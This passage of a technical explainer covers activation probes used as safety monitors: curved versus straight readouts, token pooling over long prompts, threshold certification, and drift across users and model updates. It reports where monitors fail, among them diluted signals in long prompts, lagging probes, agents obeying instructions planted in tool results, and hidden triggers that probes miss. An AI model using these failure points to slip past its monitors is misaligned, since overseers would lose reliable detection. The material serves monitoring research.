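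This smoothness is why interpolating between the probes worked. It is also why a few directions accounted for most of the variation among the nine probes, even though the activations lay on a strongly bent curve. Sarfati and colleagues stress that the shape formed by the probes is distinct from the shape formed by the activations, since the probes show which directions separate the values, not where the activations lie.

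The method needs examples at many points on the scale. The usual training objective ignores the order of those points, so it penalizes mistaking a 7 for an 8 as much as mistaking a 7 for a 1. The developer would have to change the objective to avoid this.

### Finding a curve under other features

An activation also encodes a message's topic, language and tone. Averaging the activations at each level of stakes would cancel these out if each level had many messages and these properties didn't vary with the level. Real datasets often have too few examples with exactly the same label for this to work.

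Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, offers a way to find the curve anyway. Superposition here means that the representations of different concepts add up:

h = φ(z) + η

φ(z) is the point on the curve for the value z, and η is everything else in the activation. The method, called the Manifold Probe, doesn't try to predict z directly. It searches for any function f(z) that a linear probe can predict well, and fits the function and the probe weights w at the same time by minimising

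Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

The second term penalizes large weights and the third penalizes functions that wiggle. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. The method finds the best function, then the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. An ordinary regression probe is the special case where f is fixed as f(z) = z.

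On the half circle, a linear probe can predict only mixtures of cos t and sin t, so those are the functions the search finds. It finds cos t first because cos t varies more along the curve. With noise of 0.22 in each coordinate, the best probe for cos t has an R² of 0.91 and the best probe for sin t has 0.65. A second regression then predicts the activations from each function, which gives the direction u that goes with it. Together they rebuild the curve:

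φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell tested the method on Llama 2-7B with the titles and creators of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using half of them for training. The best function at every layer was almost exactly the year itself, and its R² nearly matched that of an ordinary regression on the year. The curve therefore adds little to a straight line for reading the release year alone, although the extra dimensions contained information about decades. For places in the United States, however, the best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude.

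Adding points from a three-dimensional version of the time curve to the model's activations also shifted the release years it gave, most strongly at layers 8 and 14. So the model seems to use at least part of what the probe found.

The method has two requirements that stakes data may not meet. First, the value must be independent of everything else in the activation. If most of the high-stakes messages were about medicine, the fitted curve would bend towards medicine. Second, the method needs many more examples than the activation has dimensions, which Modell says could mean tens of thousands for the largest models. McKenzie and colleagues had about 8,000 training messages for Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions. With so few examples, Modell recommends first reducing the number of dimensions with PCA, although PCA may discard a quantity that accounts for little of the variation.

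### From tokens to a conversation

Averaging the readings of several tokens gives the same result as reading their average activation if the readout is straight, but the results can differ if it is curved. For example, if one token lies at 0 and another at 10, their average reading is 5, but their average activation is the centre of the half circle, which is equally far from every point on the curve and so has no definite reading. A developer should therefore read each token before combining them. Commas and other tokens with little bearing on the stakes will still get a reading from the nearest point, so it would make sense to weight each reading by the activation's length. None of the studies of stakes has tested this.

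The best way to combine token scores depends on how much text surrounds the important part. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most were trained only on short prompts, but the long test prompts contained whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt scored 10 per token and the rest scored 0, the mean score would be about 0.001.

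The table shows how several probes did on long prompts:

| Probe and pooling | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Nonlinear, attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Nonlinear, sum of each head's highest token score | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Nonlinear, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

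The linear probe failed mostly because it averaged across tokens, since a linear probe with a different pooling rule caught nearly all the attacks. Taking the maximum score tends to cause false alarms instead, because any one of a long prompt's many tokens can score high. The ten-token window, which uses attention to weight the tokens inside it, was a good compromise. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, cutting the share of missed attacks to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

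### From a score to an amount

The combined score still has to be converted into an amount. A developer can do this by fitting an increasing function from score to stakes on conversations whose stakes are known. For values on the half circle, this function would correct the uneven spacing of the straight readout. Without calibration data from the middle of the scale, the function's values there would be guesses.

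Calibration can't recover information that the readout has lost. Suppose each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The points for 9 and 10 differ by only 0.05 in the first coordinate, so the straight readout separates them with an AUROC of 0.64. A readout that uses both coordinates can reach 0.99, because the points are 0.31 apart when both are counted. The straight readout works better in the middle of the scale, where it separates 5 from 6 with an AUROC of 0.99.

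A partly curved readout can recover most of the loss. McKenzie and colleagues mention truncated polynomial classifiers, which add products of coordinates to a linear probe. On the half circle, one such product is enough:

5 − 4.83x + 1.84xy

This raises R² from 0.986 to 0.9997. The monitor now reads a true 9 as 9.06 and a true 10 as 9.83. A real model has thousands of coordinates and therefore millions of possible products, so a developer would need to choose a small subspace first or limit the number of terms.

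### Setting the alarm threshold

The choice of threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Google DeepMind chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks 2. Real attacks are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts would produce far more false alarms than correct alarms.

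A developer may also want a guarantee that false alarms stay below some limit. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out how many harmless cases this takes. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The threshold is too low if all m scores happen to fall below the level that 5% of harmless cases exceed. The chance of that is 0.95 to the power m. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, this chance must be no more than 0.05, so

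m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

The developer needs at least 59 harmless cases to justify a threshold, or 29 if the limit on false alarms is 10% and 299 if it is 1%. These cases don't show whether the threshold will catch anything harmful.

For a graded monitor, the "harmless" cases are those with a true value below the alarm level. If the alarm level is 7, they include the 6s, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. If a developer set the threshold using mostly 1s and 2s, it would look safe, but the monitor would often go off on moderate conversations. A monitor with several alarm levels needs enough cases for each level.

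Gao also shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. On high-stakes messages, a monitor that combined activations with word features had an AUROC of 0.957. At the threshold certified for 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 50% for activations alone and 38% for word features alone. Part of the shortfall comes from the small calibration set. With only 69 harmless cases, the threshold had to be set at the highest harmless score, and the false-alarm rate in the test was only 0.7%. More harmless cases could have justified a lower threshold.

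Optimising a probe for AUROC can make it a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe only for performance at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% false-alarm rate it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%. At a 5% rate, the same approach made results worse.

The unit of counting matters as well. If a harmless task gives a monitor n independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability p, the chance of at least one is

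1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five messages, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. A threshold that looks acceptable per message can therefore interrupt most long tasks. Developers can address this by setting the threshold based on the highest score in each harmless task.

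Activations don't give a monitor any information that the text lacks. As Gao points out, a fixed model computes its activations entirely from the text it has read, so an ideal monitor with the same text and unlimited computing power could do at least as well. A probe therefore can't detect a writer's intentions if the text contains no trace of them. The advantage of activations is that the model has already done much of the necessary computation, so a probe may learn from a few thousand examples what a text classifier would need far more data or computation to learn.

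A probe can pass conversations that score close to the threshold to a larger monitor. In the Gemini system, the probe decides alone when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and a language model checks the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash on all of them, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. A curved readout could improve the choice of which cases to send. On the half circle, a message of moderate stakes and a message with no clear signal both score about 5 with a straight-line readout, but only the second has a short activation vector. The monitor could therefore record the first as moderate and send the second for checking.

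### A monitor that scores every token

An alarm at the end of a conversation may come too late to prevent harm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that updates its score after each token. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads activations from Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. It compresses each activation and feeds the result into a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of the conversation from one token to the next. The score for a command can then depend on a request made much earlier.

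The labels are also finer than usual, because a language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and answered a fixed set of questions about each. The training data contained about a million labelled chunks. Labelling each chunk separately allows the score to rise during a harmful request and fall again if the monitored model refuses.

Alfano and colleagues first chose separate thresholds for requests and for the model's assistance, because harmless chunks of the two kinds have different scores. They then shifted both thresholds together until the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. On test data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. But the probe was trained on labels made with many model calls per chunk, while Kimi K3 used only one call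 per chunk. On isolated requests, language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

The probe produces a continuous score, but its training labels had only two values. Chunks that the labelling process couldn't classify as "harmful" or "harmless" got no label and weren't used directly in training or evaluation. As with the stakes data, the uncertain cases are missing, so a score of 0.5 doesn't show that a request is half as harmful as one that scores 1.

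### When the test data isn't like the real data

A certified threshold holds only if new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases. Gao tested this with monitors that predicted whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B would follow instructions planted in its tool results. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced false-alarm rates of 18.7 to 20.0% on the test tasks, even though there were 100 harmless calibration cases. For the activation probe, a gap that large had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the data had not changed. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%.

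In another experiment, on web tasks, Gao had only 23 harmless calibration cases, too few to certify a threshold even for a 10% false-alarm rate, so the monitor raised no alarms. A developer who reported this as a false-alarm rate of zero would mislead people, because a monitor that never raises an alarm can't catch anything either.

The false-alarm rate can also vary widely between uses. At the same 5% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 5.4% of harmless test conversations, 0.6% of ordinary coding sessions and 5.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions. A company that serves security professionals would see about ten times as many false alarms as one that serves other programmers, if each question or session counts as one case. Developers should therefore measure false alarms separately for each main group of users. For a 5% limit, this takes at least 59 harmless cases per group.

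Changes in the questions or the model affect the reading as well as the threshold. Correctness probes often fail on new kinds of question, and further training can change the direction that separates tests from real use. After any update to the model, a developer should refit the readout or at least check it on labelled examples from across the scale. A reading may also fail when someone deliberately tries to distort it.

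### Reading activations during live use

Most tools for reading activations are meant for research and handle one experiment at a time. A server that runs a model for many users processes their tokens together in batches, and the position of each user's tokens in the batch changes at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that tracks which activation belongs to which user and token. The library has experimental support for vLLM, a common program for serving models.

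A developer using the library can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe has to finish before the model generates the next token, so it can stop a reply almost immediately. If it takes too long, the developer's settings determine whether the reply continues or stops. In vLLM, waiting for one user's probe delays everyone in the same batch, and the reply usually continues for at least one more token after an alarm. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and doesn't delay the reply, but it can fall behind. When Khatri made a probe artificially slow, it missed about half of the activations unless the model waited for it. Missing that many would be tolerable for a moving average of the stakes, but not for a monitor that depends on catching one short passage.

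A monitor can also read the wrong numbers. In some models, vLLM doesn't add an MLP's output to the residual stream until the next layer. A program that reads the layer's first output would get only the MLP's contribution, so a probe trained on the residual stream would give meaningless readings. The library adds the two parts and checks the result against another program's.

There is limited evidence on how much a monitor slows a model down. Khatri measured this only with GPT-2 on a laptop processor, where the overhead was too small to distinguish from normal variation. Alfano and colleagues measured their own probe with Beam running on four graphics processors and 64 simultaneous users. Running the probe on a fifth processor reduced output by 0.6%, while running it on the original four reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

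### Choosing a straight or a curved readout

A linear probe is enough for a monitor with one alarm level if a flat boundary can separate the cases above that level from those below. On the half circle, a straight line can do this for any alarm level. The developer should train the probe on cases above and below the alarm level, including some close to it, instead of fitting a line to the whole scale. A line fitted to the whole scale gives 9 and 10 almost the same reading, but a boundary trained to separate them can also use the second coordinate.

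A linear probe can read some quantities almost as accurately as a more complicated probe, even when the model represents them along a curve. This was true of character count and release year. Linear probes also need fewer labeled examples, and their errors are easier to predict when an activation is weak.

A more flexible probe can also give false reassurance. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a model whose harmful behaviour depends on a trigger that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random. A nonlinear probe could fit its training examples perfectly, but the paper proves that it would do no better than guessing on new ones. This is a worst case. If the trigger is simpler, a nonlinear probe may still succeed where a linear one fails. The amount of data also matters. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the recurrent probe for Beam did about as well as a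 simpler network that read each token separately, and it outperformed that network at locating harmful chunks only with more data.

A curved readout is worth the extra effort if the monitor has to report accurate amounts near the ends of the scale, or if several teams will set their own alarm levels. It is necessary if the curve doubles back. On the earlier three-quarter circle, a straight line through the ends gave level 2 a lower reading than level 1. Calibration can't fix this, because some readings correspond to more than one level. A curved readout also lets the monitor measure distance from the curve, which helps it tell a moderate value from no signal.

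A developer can test whether a line or a curve reads a real quantity better by fitting a calibrated line and a curve to the same examples, leaving out all those rated 3 or 7, and comparing their errors on the omitted examples. The developer should also compare how many high-stakes cases each catches at the chosen false-alarm rate. If the curve does better only on the first test, it is useful for reports but not for alarms.
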